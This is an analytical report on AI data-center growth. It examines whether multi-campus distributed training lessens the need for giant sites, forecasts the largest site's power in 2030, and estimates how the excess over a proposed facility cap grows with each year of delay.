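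Individual contracts may still contain such a clause, and the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's stock-market filing are the best public place to look for one. Force majeure clauses often list acts of government, although many exclude the duty to pay rent. A clause like the one Oracle invoked might only postpone the rent while the debt kept growing. IBTimes UK, citing Reuters, reports that about 80 percent of the $518 billion Anthropic had earlier expected to spend was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Under those terms, the tenant would bear most of the loss on capacity already delivered, unless a court decided that a legal limit released it from the contract.

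## Will training across several campuses stop the largest site from growing?

A company that can't get 5 GW of power in one place may be able to get 1 GW in each of five places. If five such campuses could train one model together at little extra cost, the queues for grid connections and turbines would push companies toward more sites instead of larger ones.

### What the campuses have to exchange

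A model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. For each batch of training text, the chips calculate a gradient, a list of how much and in which direction to change each parameter. The gradient therefore has as many entries as the model has parameters. Chips that work on different parts of the batch get different gradients, which they have to combine before they can update the model.

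The simplest way to divide this work among campuses is data parallelism. One training step has five parts:

1. Every campus starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each campus takes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity.
3. Each runs its share through its own copy and calculates a gradient.
4. The campuses send each other their gradients and average them.
5. Each campus applies the average to its copy, so all the copies are identical again.

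The result is the same as if one campus had processed the whole batch, but the chips may have to wait during the fourth part. Developers can also split up a model's layers, or even single calculations. Those methods exchange data many times within a step, so they work best inside one campus.

Developers can't avoid frequent exchanges between campuses just by using larger batches, because above a certain batch size, extra text hardly improves the gradient. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts that size at 1.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a future training run on 2,000 trillion tokens. The run would take about 1.8 million steps, and finishing it in 100 days would allow 4.8 seconds per step.

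### A trillion parameters over 1,100 km

Suppose two campuses 1,100 km apart train a model with one trillion parameters and send each number in the gradient in 16 bits. In every step, each campus has to send

10<sup>12</sup> × 16 bits = 16 terabits

to the other. The time this takes is

time = data ÷ bandwidth + distance × 5 microseconds per km

because light needs about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre in optical fibre. The table compares two links with a training step of five seconds.

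| Link | Sending | Travel | Total | Share of a 5-second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business internet connection, 10 gigabits a second | 1,600 s | 0.006 s | about 27 minutes | 320 times the step |
| Dedicated fibre, 100 terabits a second | 0.16 s | 0.006 s | about 0.17 s | 3 percent |

The chips would be idle more than 99 percent of the time on the slow link, while training over the fast one would take at most 3 percent longer. If each step took one second, that limit would rise to 17 percent, but developers can avoid part of this delay by sending the gradient for the model's last layers while the chips are still computing the gradient for the earlier ones.

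Distance itself adds almost nothing, but the campuses need bandwidth, which a rich company can buy. With the standard equipment in Epoch AI's study, one pair of fibres carries 51 terabits a second, so two pairs would be enough for this example.

### A 10 GW run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's study tests the idea on a much larger model, with 72 trillion parameters. In its scenario, a 4,800 km ring of fibre connects 23 data centers in the eastern half of the United States. Each sits next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together the data centers would have 10 GW of facility power, or roughly 7.5 GW of IT power.

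The study allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, 5 percent of the step. To meet that limit, each link in the ring would have to carry 6,000 terabits a second, thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The exchange would then take about 0.22 seconds, and a 100-day run would take at most five days longer than on a single campus.

Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 0.2 percent of the study's combined allowance of $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the computing hardware.

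Real networks may cost much more. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies. Those deals probably cover a far larger network than the one in the study. But even $10 billion would add only about 4 percent to the cost of the imaginary cluster, so the cost of fibre is unlikely to determine whether a company builds one campus or several.

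The power supply is a weaker part of the plan. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, produces only 2 percent of what it could in a year, because the grid needs it only when demand peaks. A data center next door would compete with other customers for its power during those hours. Epoch AI acknowledges that these plants probably couldn't spare that much capacity, and treats them as a sign of what is available nearby. It also cites an estimate that the American grid has room for 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

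The $410 million also leaves out the difficulty of running such a network. A company would need permits for 23 sites and for fibre across many states. Any of the links could fail during training, and under plain data parallelism the other 22 sites have to wait for the slowest one.

### Methods that need less bandwidth

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each campus trains its copy of the model alone for many steps, perhaps 100 or 500. It then compares the result with the model it started from. If θ<sub>old</sub> is the shared starting model and θ<sub>m</sub> is the copy at campus m after those steps, the M campuses calculate the average change:

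Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>m</sub>)

They use Δ like an ordinary gradient to update the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds, then start again from the new version. With 500 steps between exchanges, they send 500 times less data.

But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central weakness. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites measurements in which going from one group of chips to eight did as much harm as dividing the computing by 1.5. If the harm kept growing at that rate, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much computing as one site.

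That would be a bad bargain for a company with gigawatt campuses, because a third of the computing in Epoch AI's $240 billion cluster would be worth $80 billion, about 200 times the estimated cost of the fibre. Such a company would do better to buy bandwidth and use ordinary data parallelism. DiLoCo in this form suits groups that can't afford dedicated fibre, such as Prime Intellect, which trained a 10-billion-parameter model over the internet on computers in many places. In that run, the computers worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged data for 7 minutes.

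Newer versions lose much less. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) splits the model into 24 fragments. Each group of chips sends one fragment per training step and keeps computing while the data travels. A central program on ordinary processors combines the fragments from whichever groups are ready, so a slow or broken group doesn't stop the rest.

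For the trillion-parameter model above, one fragment would be about 0.67 terabits. Two campuses with five-second steps would need a link of about 130 gigabits a second. Finishing an ordinary exchange in a quarter of a second would need 64 terabits a second. Sending four bits per number instead of 16 would cut the 130 gigabits to about 33. Google's team found that four bits raised the model's error by 0.09 percent, but two bits raised it by 32 percent.

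The paper's largest run with reported test scores trained a 5-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens. The model trained by eight separate groups averaged 69.8 percent on text tests, and the one trained in the ordinary way averaged 70.1. On image tests it was ahead by 0.1 points. Differences this small are probably noise.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections that carried only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. This speedup is weak evidence of what large companies would gain, since nobody had bought extra bandwidth for the conventional method. The paper calls the comparison somewhat contrived.

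The main doubt is whether the results hold for much larger models. The 5-billion-parameter run took 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about one 17,000th of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which SpaceXAI released in 2025. Using more groups can also hurt performance. A smaller model scored 33.6 percent on image tests with 16 groups and 37.6 percent with eight, though its text scores were about the same. The team thinks larger models and more training data would reduce this loss, and its other results suggest the same, but nobody has published a comparison at close to the scale of frontier models.

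More recent papers try to reduce the waiting time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly instead of synchronizing them exactly, and reports results comparable to or nearly the same as DiLoCo's. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, November 2026) continues computing throughout the exchange. Earlier methods did this by applying out-of-date changes or letting the copies drift further apart. LACCO instead alternates between two versions of the model, computing on one while the changes to the other are in transit. It had the lowest error of the methods that overlap computing and communication, but the largest model tested had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the tests used at most 16 workers.

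### What companies have built

Google has the longest record of training across data centers. It trained its first Gemini model in several of them, though Transformer notes that their number and the distances between them are unknown. For Gemini 2.5, Google split each batch across separate buildings. Epoch AI suspects these were close together, perhaps two to four on a single campus. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* says Google DeepMind has also trained models across more than one campus. In a test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

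Microsoft is building its Fairwater sites to work together over long distances. The Atlanta site, which began operating in October 2025 according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, connects directly to the Wisconsin site. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts the distance between them at roughly 700 miles (1,100 km). The network also includes older AI supercomputers, and Microsoft added over 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in one year. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, said in TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* that training a model now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that."

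A connection between two campuses doesn't prove that they train models together. Microsoft says the network lets it move different kinds of work to wherever chips are free, which would be useful even if each large training run stayed on one campus. The announcement doesn't name any model that Microsoft has trained on both campuses.

### Many medium sites, or a few very large ones?

Some forecasters expect power shortages to spread growth over many medium sites. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a projection by Pilz and colleagues that the leading system would need 9 GW in June 2030 if past growth continued. They thought companies could probably get the chips and the money, but that the power needed might lead them to train in several locations. An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, gives a range of 1 to 5 GW for a single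 campus by 2030 and 2 to 45 GW for a network of sites. These ranges overlap, so even on this view a network isn't necessary below about 5 GW.

However, single sites may grow fast enough for companies to keep training in one place for now. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million H100e, and that Microsoft's Wisconsin campus would have twice that. Epoch AI thought training on one campus would probably remain normal for those two years, but was far from certain.

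That calculation looks weaker a year later, because the Wisconsin campus has been delayed until 2028. The largest site in late 2027 is more likely to be Colossus 2, after its expansion to 1,531 MW. With its present mix of chips, it would then have about 1.8 million H100e, so the forecast run would need nearly 40 percent more computing power than the whole site has. Unless SpaceXAI trained for longer or installed better chips, a run of that size would have to use two campuses or wait a few months.

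The disagreement is mostly about when companies will spread training across campuses, and at what scale. Epoch AI, which has supplied arguments for both views, expects companies to secure sites with as much power as they can and to connect several only when they have no other option. It expects clusters over 10 GW to be networks of sites ranging from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

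Companies have good reasons to prefer a single campus. They need regulatory approval for only one place, construction may cost less, and the training software is simpler. A large campus can also run any training method that works across several campuses, but the reverse isn't true. If the next important method needs much more communication, a company with five smaller campuses might have to train on just one of them, while a company with a single 5 GW campus could still use its full capacity.

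Companies' behavior also supports the second view, at least up to a few gigawatts. Microsoft has one of the most developed long-distance networks, yet it is building the campus due to set the size record in 2028. If distributed training removed the reason for very large sites, Microsoft should be among the first to stop building them. The best counterexample is Google, which owns the most AI computing capacity but none of the five largest sites. Its experience with training across data centers may be part of the reason, although it also had many sites to expand before the AI boom.

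### Work that tolerates distance

Answering customers' questions needs hardly any coordination between sites. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and improves using scores for its attempts, needs less coordination than ordinary training. Most of the computing can go into generating the attempts, which many separate sites can do at once. A smaller group of closely connected chips then uses the scores to update the model.

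The sites that generate attempts send back text, which takes up very little bandwidth, instead of exchanging gradients. From time to time they receive a new version of the model. A trillion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers could reach them in under three minutes over a link of 100 gigabits a second. They can keep working with the old version while the new one arrives, and Epoch AI notes that they are often two to five versions behind.

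In INTELLECT-2, another Prime Intellect project, generating attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. If a large company had the same split, only 1 GW of a 5 GW system would have to be close together. But Prime Intellect shifted work toward generation to suit its scattered computers, so the share at a large company could be quite different.

This shift weakens one reason for very large sites, but sites such as Colossus 2 already do much more than train one model. Owners build large campuses partly because power, permits and construction crews are already there, and those advantages remain if the work changes from training to answering questions. Epoch AI wrote that its hypothetical 10 GW cluster would in practice spend much of its computing on reinforcement learning and generating training data. It still expected companies to prefer single large campuses where possible.

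### What this means for the largest site

Distributed training will probably not stop the largest site from growing over the next few years, though it makes a site of 10 GW or more less necessary. Below about 5 GW, a company that has found the power has little reason to split its campus. Above that, each further gigawatt in one place gets harder to supply, and a second campus with a good fibre link becomes the easier choice. A government might still prefer a single site. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* argues that a national project could power one of about 7.4 GW without much difficulty.

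Better distributed methods could even make large campuses more attractive. In a simulation by Douillard, Rush and colleagues with 1.2 million chips, chips failed more than once a minute. Conventional training with automatic recovery did useful work 58 percent of the time, and dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised that to 88 percent. The owner of a giant campus could get the same benefit at a single site. An article in Data Center Richness about the same research also predicts that distributed computing will supplement the largest clusters instead of replacing them.

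A facility cap limits how much computing is in one place, but distributed training lets developers use computing in several places to train one model. The better the methods for doing this become, the less a limit on each site restrains the development of the most capable models. Governments that wanted to restrain it would also need rules about total computing or about training itself. Those rules would be harder to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes large decentralized collections of chips among the things inspectors would have to rule out.

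## How large could the largest site be in 2030?

Forecasts for 2030 range from about 1 GW to 16 GW, partly because they measure different things. Some are for the largest campus, and others are for the largest training run, which may use half a campus or several campuses at once.

### Forecasts for one site

The simplest method is to extend a trend. Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus 1, which needed 300 MW in March 2025, and assumed that the leading system's power would keep doubling about every 13 months. That gives 1 GW in June 2027, 2 GW in June 2028, 5 GW in June 2029 and 9 GW in June 2030, as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce. These figures include cooling, so 9 GW corresponds to roughly 6.4 to 7.5 GW of IT power. The 2030 system would contain two million chips, with hardware costing $200 billion.

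Counting the sites that companies are already building is more reliable, but the count is incomplete for 2030 because a building that opens then may not have foundations yet. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is the largest in Epoch AI's ranking, at 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028. Some entries in Epoch AI's database run to 2030, but Epoch AI thinks the database captures the record sites only up to 2028.

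Companies themselves plan larger sites. Meta designed Hyperion for 5 GW, and the United Arab Emirates plans a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is building a Stargate site for OpenAI. If both figures refer to facility power, each campus would have 3.6 to 4.2 GW of IT power.

Bye and Epoch AI (in its older study) based their estimates on the constraints instead. Both considered a single 5 GW campus possible by 2030, though the low end of Epoch AI's range was 1 GW. Bye also expected the US to have room for anywhere from a handful to a few dozen 1 GW sites.

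### Forecasts for one training run

The highest figure, 16 GW, is for a training run. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, worked with Epoch AI on a forecast of how much power the largest run will need. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) puts it at 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The calculation behind it is

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

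The computing used in the largest runs has grown 4.2 times a year. EPRI assumes that hardware will do 33 to 52 percent more work per watt each year, and that runs will last 10 to 20 percent longer each year. With the middle of both ranges, power grows by

4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6

times a year. Duration makes a large difference here. Many recent runs took close to 100 days, and 15 percent growth would bring that to about 200 days by 2030. A developer willing to wait 400 days could do the same run with half the power. It couldn't wait much longer than that, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it.

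EPRI distinguishes these figures from the size of a data center, since a run may use only part of one campus or be spread over several. It thinks getting more than a few gigawatts at one site could be extremely difficult, and it isn't sure a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030, even across several sites.

Other forecasts blur this distinction. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which estimated that one site might need as much as 1 GW for training by 2028, and 8 GW by 2030. RAND based this on the growth of training runs, so the estimates apply to a site only if developers keep each run in one place. Pilz was also the lead author of that report, so its 8 GW figure doesn't independently support his 9 GW. The think tank IFP wrote that staying at the forefront of AI would probably require five-gigawatt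 clusters within five years. That is a claim about what developers will need, which they may not get.

### How the older forecasts have done

Late 2026 is early to judge forecasts for 2030, but several of them also made predictions for earlier dates. The first four rows of the table use facility power.

| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, April 2025 | 600 MW in June 2026 | about 1,320 MW |
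| RAND, quoted by TweakTown | up to 1 GW in one place by 2028 | New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026 |
| Bye | a handful to a few dozen 1 GW sites by 2030 | three by late November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | five 1 GW sites in 2026 | three by late November |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2 in 2026 | 1.475 million |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | a record of 1.1 million H100e until October 2027 | 1.475 million in November 2026 |

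The trend forecasts were too low. Pilz and colleagues had projected 300,000 chips for the leading system, but Colossus 2 had about 440,000 in June 2026. One likely reason is that they used the average growth of all leading systems, including government supercomputers. They noted that using the growth of company-owned systems alone would have given higher values.

Epoch AI's June forecast went wrong within months because it left out an expansion at a site Epoch AI already tracked. By August, Epoch AI had included a third building at Colossus 2 and projected 1.8 million H100e for early 2027. In October, it cut its projection for the Cedar Rapids campus, due a year later, by 39 percent. These two cases are weak evidence that forecasts based on a list of construction sites can leave out quick additions in the next year and still overestimate capacity in the year after.

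### Announced and delivered size

Companies have a mixed record of building sites as large as they announced, on schedule. EPRI reported in 2025 that OpenAI planned a 1.2 GW data center in Abilene with 400,000 chips by 2026. In November 2026 the site had about 1.15 GW of facility power and, judging by its computing capacity, roughly 400,000 chips. Bye reported that Meta hoped to bring 1 GW online in 2025 at its largest data center, but according to Epoch AI, Meta's largest operating site had only 676 MW in late November 2026.

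Both 5 GW campuses are projected to be less than half complete in January 2028. In June, Epoch AI projected that the Abu Dhabi site would have 2 million H100e by then. If its chips are as efficient as those Epoch expects at Hyperion, they would need about 0.9 GW of IT power, roughly a quarter of the site's announced size. Hyperion should have about 1.63 GW by the same date, around 40 percent of its announced size. To finish Hyperion by the end of 2030, Meta would have to add about 0.85 GW a year for three years. SpaceXAI has added about 0.9 GW a year at Colossus 2 since October 2025, so the pace is possible, but no company has sustained it for three years.

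### Three growth cases

The record site had 1.25 GW at the end of 2026. If its power grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the record at the end of 2030 will be

1.25 GW × *g*<sup>4</sup>

The fast case assumes the largest site grows 2.3-fold a year, the rate of the past two years. The middle case assumes it doubles each year, as leading systems have since 2019. The slow case assumes it grows 1.5-fold a year, the rate implied by construction up to 2028.

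| Date | Slow (1.5) | Middle (2.0) | Fast (2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1.9 GW | 2.5 GW | 2.9 GW |
| Mid-May 2028 | 2.2 GW | 3.2 GW | 3.9 GW |
| End of 2028 | 2.8 GW | 5 GW | 6.6 GW |
| End of 2029 | 4.2 GW | 10 GW | 15 GW |
| End of 2030 | 6.3 GW | 20 GW | 35 GW |

The slow case gives 2.18 GW for mid-May 2028, close to the 2.26 GW that Epoch AI expects Fairwater to have when it opens then. The figures agree partly because Epoch AI derived the slow case's growth factor of 1.5 from the same construction forecasts. At the end of 2027, however, the largest site should still be Colossus 2 at 1.53 GW, which is below even the slow case's 1.9 GW.

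An error in the estimate of Colossus 2's current size would carry through to the 2030 figure. Epoch AI's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 either way, so the slow case could give 4.5 to 8.9 GW. The growth rate matters more, since raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 triples the result.

### What each case would require

The next table applies the earlier figures for cost, chips and turbines to each case. The turbine figures include spares and are for a site with no grid connection.

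| Requirement | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 7.6–8.9 GW | 24–28 GW | 42–49 GW |
| Cost at $44 billion per GW | $280 billion | $880 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Chips like those at Colossus 2 | 7.5 million H100e | 24 million | 42 million |
| Share of estimated 2026 chip output | 19–28% | 60–89% | over 100% |
| Gas turbines | about 10 GW | about 30 GW | about 50 GW |
| Average addition per year | 1.3 GW | 4.7 GW | 8.4 GW |

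The fast case is not feasible. The site's turbines would take all of GE Vernova's planned output for two years, and most of the heavy turbines that will run in 2030 already have buyers. The site would also need nearly as much power as the little over 50 GW that EPRI expected all American AI data centers to have in 2030.

The middle case is almost as hard to believe for a single site. Chips might not prevent it, since 24 million H100e would be a modest share of production in 2030 if output kept doubling. Money would be a serious problem, because the campus would cost $880 billion, while the Stargate programme announced $500 billion for all its sites together. Power would be harder still, because the campus would need most of the 30 GW that the grid operator PJM expects all the data centers in its region to add by 2030. The middle case also requires 5 GW by the end of 2028, more than twice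 the capacity of the largest site due that year. A builder as fast as SpaceXAI might just manage that if it broke ground now with its chips, turbines and permits already secured. It would then have to double the site in 2029 and again in 2030.

A company could still assemble 20 GW across many campuses. Fibre is cheap compared with chips, so the company would have little reason to accept the difficulties of building it all in one place.

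The slow case is possible but difficult. A very rich company could find $280 billion over several years, and the chips would be a small part of world output each year. But 6.3 GW of IT power is about 50 percent more than Hyperion would have at its full announced size. SoftBank's turbine contract for Ohio would support a site this large, if SoftBank carries it out in full. The site would also have to grow by an average of 1.3 GW a year, about 40 percent faster than SpaceXAI's recent pace at Colossus 2.

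### What could change the picture

A fall in investment is the most obvious reason the record could end up much lower. Bye thought that if the AI boom collapsed, even 1 GW sites might never appear. Companies have since built them, so a collapse would now stop the later stages of campuses. If lenders and shareholders stopped paying for new buildings in 2027, the record would probably stay between 1.5 and 2.3 GW, depending on which owners finished what they had started.

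The effect of a safety pause would depend on what it stopped. If companies or governments halted only the training of new models, site owners would still have customers to serve. EPRI points out that owners can switch training clusters to other work and are unlikely to leave such expensive hardware idle. Halting construction would have a much larger effect. Losing one of the four years of growth would lower the slow case from 6.3 to 4.2 GW, and losing two would lower it to 2.8 GW.

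The largest site could be bigger if on-site power arrived faster. If turbine makers expanded sooner than planned, or other buyers gave up their places in the queue, an owner could add buildings as fast as crews could finish them. A site that added 1.5 GW a year from now on would have about 7.3 GW at the end of 2030. Bye considers easier permitting the most important possible change in the United States. Small modular reactors would probably come too late, since some experts expect the first ones only around 2030. A government that treated AI as a national project could also override many local obstacles, and Epoch AI thinks such a project could supply about 7.4 GW to one site.

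A record site could also appear abroad, most likely in the Gulf, where governments want to host very large campuses. China is less likely on present evidence. In November, Epoch AI projected 453 MW for Huawei's site in Wuhu, less than half of what New Carlisle has today.

### A range for 2030

The largest site will probably have between 3 and 7 GW of IT power at the end of 2030, most likely a little under 5 GW. This range is a judgement, and there is perhaps a one in five chance that the true figure falls outside it.

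Several rough calculations give similar sizes. If SpaceXAI or another company kept adding 0.9 GW a year to a site that starts at 1.25 GW, the site would reach 4.9 GW. Hyperion would have about 4.2 GW at full size. The slow case, at 6.3 GW, is near the top of the range because it requires construction to keep speeding up after 2028.

The record site's share of the world's AI power gives a looser check. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 20.4 GW of facility power and about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If they also have about 45 percent of its AI power, the world total is around 45 GW, and Colossus 2 accounts for 4 percent of it. EPRI expected a world total of over 100 GW in 2030, while RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) gives a possible 327 GW. A site with the same 4 percent share in 2030 would have 4 to 13 GW of facility power, or roughly 3 to 10 GW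 of IT power. EPRI's total now looks too low, because its growth path gives only 16 to 17 GW for 2026, less than the tracked sites already have.

Events in the next two years should narrow the range a good deal. Colossus 2 should reach 1.53 GW in early 2027. Because SpaceXAI has been the fastest builder so far, a long delay would suggest that the largest site in 2030 will be toward the low end of the range. Later in 2027, permits and satellite images should show whether Meta has begun the parts of Hyperion beyond the first 2 GW, and whether SoftBank is putting up buildings in Ohio to match its turbines.

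Much of the uncertainty should be gone by the end of 2028. If construction takes 22 months from foundations to operation, as it did at New Carlisle, most of the capacity that will be running at the end of 2030 will be visible in satellite images by early 2029. The turbines for Ohio and the first two power plants for Hyperion should also be arriving. If Fairwater slips again and the largest site is below 2 GW at the end of 2028, a more sensible range for 2030 would be 2 to 4.5 GW. If a site has passed 3.5 GW by the end of 2028, a more sensible range would be 5 to 8 GW.

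## How far does the gap between a cap and the largest site widen with each year of delay?

Under a cap of 1 GW, the largest site would already be 25 percent over the limit. Each year without an agreement widens the gap, which negotiators can measure as a ratio or as an excess in gigawatts. Let S(t) be the record site's IT power *t* years after the end of 2026, C the cap, and *g* the factor by which the record grows each year. Then

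S(t) = 1.25 GW × *g*<sup>t</sup>

ratio = S(t) ÷ C

excess = S(t) − C

The ratio lets readers compare caps set in different units. The excess is the capacity that somebody would have to switch off, so it can be expressed in chips, buildings and money.

A year of delay multiplies the ratio by *g* and, if the record site is already over the cap, adds (*g* − 1) × S(t) to the excess. Neither effect depends on where the cap is set. In the slow case, where the record grows 1.5-fold a year, waiting during 2027 adds 0.6 GW to the excess and waiting during 2030 adds 2.1 GW, so the first year of delay adds the least.

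### A cap of 1 GW

The table compares the slow case with the fast case, where the record grows 2.3-fold a year. The costs cover only the record site and use Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt. With a cap of exactly 1 GW, the ratio equals the site's size in gigawatts.

| End of | Ratio, slow | Excess, slow | Cost of excess, slow | Ratio, fast | Excess, fast | Cost of excess, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
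| 2026 | 1.25 | 0.25 GW | $11 billion | 1.25 | 0.25 GW | $11 billion |
| 2027 | 1.9 | 0.9 GW | $39 billion | 2.9 | 1.9 GW | $83 billion |
| 2028 | 2.8 | 1.8 GW | $80 billion | 6.6 | 5.6 GW | $247 billion |
| 2029 | 4.2 | 3.2 GW | $142 billion | 15 | 14 GW | $625 billion |
| 2030 | 6.3 | 5.3 GW | $234 billion | 35 | 34 GW | $1.5 trillion |

The fast figures for later years extrapolate the recent trend, but nobody could supply a 35 GW site with turbines by 2030. The largest site will probably be 3 to 7 GW at the end of 2030, which would exceed the cap by 2 to 6 GW.

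The costs are what the owner paid for the equipment, and a sudden cap would destroy only part of that value. In the earlier example of a 2 GW campus cut to 1 GW on its opening day, investors and guarantors lost about half of what the second gigawatt had cost. If the same share of the excess were lost in the slow case, the loss would be about $5 billion now and $117 billion at the end of 2030.

The record also grows in jumps, which the smooth curves don't show. If the sites under construction open on schedule, Colossus 2 will reach 1.53 GW in February 2027 and no site will overtake it until January 2028. The excess over the cap would stay at 0.53 GW for ten months, then more than double to 1.26 GW by mid-May 2028, when Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is due to be complete. The largest site would therefore be the same size whether a cap took effect in March or December 2027.

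The nine months would still matter, because builders would be finishing three larger campuses. The buildings and power equipment for Fairwater's capacity above the first gigawatt cost about $18 billion at Epoch AI's prices, and Microsoft will have spent most of that before the site sets a record. The calculation also assumes that owners don't speed up construction to get ahead of a limit.

### More sites over the line

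A cap applies to every site, so the record alone understates the effect of delay. Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle exceed 1 GW today, and together they are 0.28 GW over. In Epoch AI's September data, eight sites exceed 1 GW by the end of 2028:

| Site | Expected IT power by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 MW |
| Stargate, New Mexico | 1,750 MW |
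| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,531 MW |
| Stargate, Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 MW |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 1,133 MW |
| Goodnight, Texas | 1,006 MW |

The Hyperion figure comes from Epoch AI's November ranking and is slightly lower than the one in the September ranking. The eight sites would total 12.6 GW, 4.6 GW more than a cap of 1 GW per site would allow. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that excess would cost $204 billion to build, compared with about $12 billion for today's excess. The combined excess would grow 16-fold in two years, while the largest site's excess would grow about fivefold.

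The count could easily be wrong by several sites. Since September, Epoch AI has cut its forecast of computing capacity at Cedar Rapids by more than a third, and if the power falls in proportion, that site will stay below 1 GW. But eight more sites are due to have between about 820 and 1,000 MW, and an ordinary estimation error could put any of them over 1 GW. One is the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI lists at exactly 1,000 MW in January 2028. A 1 GW cap would allow it only if the cap permitted sites of exactly 1 GW.

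### A cap of 5 GW

A higher cap gives negotiators more time. The number of years before the record site reaches a cap is

years = ln(C ÷ 1.25 GW) ÷ ln *g*

For a cap of 5 GW, this is 3.4 years in the slow case, 2.0 in the middle case (where the record doubles each year) and 1.7 in the fast case. The table gives the dates when the record site would reach each of three possible caps.

| Cap | Slow | Middle | Fast |
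|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | February 2028 | September 2027 | July 2027 |
| 3 GW | February 2029 | April 2028 | January 2028 |
| 5 GW | June 2030 | December 2028 | August 2028 |

According to construction plans, the first site will reach 2 GW in May 2028, slightly later than in the slow case. If the largest site's capacity grew by only 0.9 GW a year from today's level, roughly SpaceXAI's recent pace, it would reach 5 GW in early 2031.

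Delay doesn't force anyone to switch off equipment until the largest site reaches the cap. If governments agreed on 5 GW at the end of 2030 in the slow case, the largest site would be 1.3 GW over the cap, at a cost of $58 billion instead of $234 billion. But a 5 GW cap wouldn't restrain anyone until the largest site had quadrupled. Its main value would be to rule out the much larger sites that might follow.

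Long negotiations could use up even this much headroom. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons in 1991. If talks on a cap started now and took three years, the largest site would reach 4.2 GW by the end of them in the slow case and 10 GW in the middle case.

### A threshold of 16 chips

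The lowest published threshold is the 16 H100e in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, that much hardware would draw about 14 kilowatts, a small part of the power one modern rack uses. Colossus 2 has about 92,000 times the threshold's computing capacity.

The threshold only decides which groups of chips inspectors monitor, so that ratio doesn't make it unworkable, as it would a cap. Owners would have 120 days to move groups above the threshold into facilities declared to an international body. The owner of a gigawatt site could comply without removing any chips, though separate rules would restrict what the owner could train there. Another year of growth at Colossus 2 would make almost no difference to this part of the agreement.

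Delay would leave inspectors with more chips to find. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If they make another 27 to 40 million in 2026, the total to trace will more than double in a year. Many of those chips will be in large data centers that intelligence agencies probably know about. The rest will be harder to trace. Scher and colleagues also warn that governments may start building secret facilities as they realise what AI could do for them.

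Better algorithms would also make the threshold less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. To offer the same assurance, the threshold would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100e to about 5 after one year and 0.6 after three, which is less than one chip.

### A cap in watts admits more computing every year

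According to Epoch AI, the record site's computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year and its power by a factor of 2.3, so its computing per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A 1 GW site with chips like those at Colossus 2 holds about 1.2 million H100e. If computing per watt keeps growing at that rate, a new 1 GW site would hold 2.4 million H100e at the end of 2028 and about 5 million at the end of 2030, more than three times what Colossus 2 holds now.

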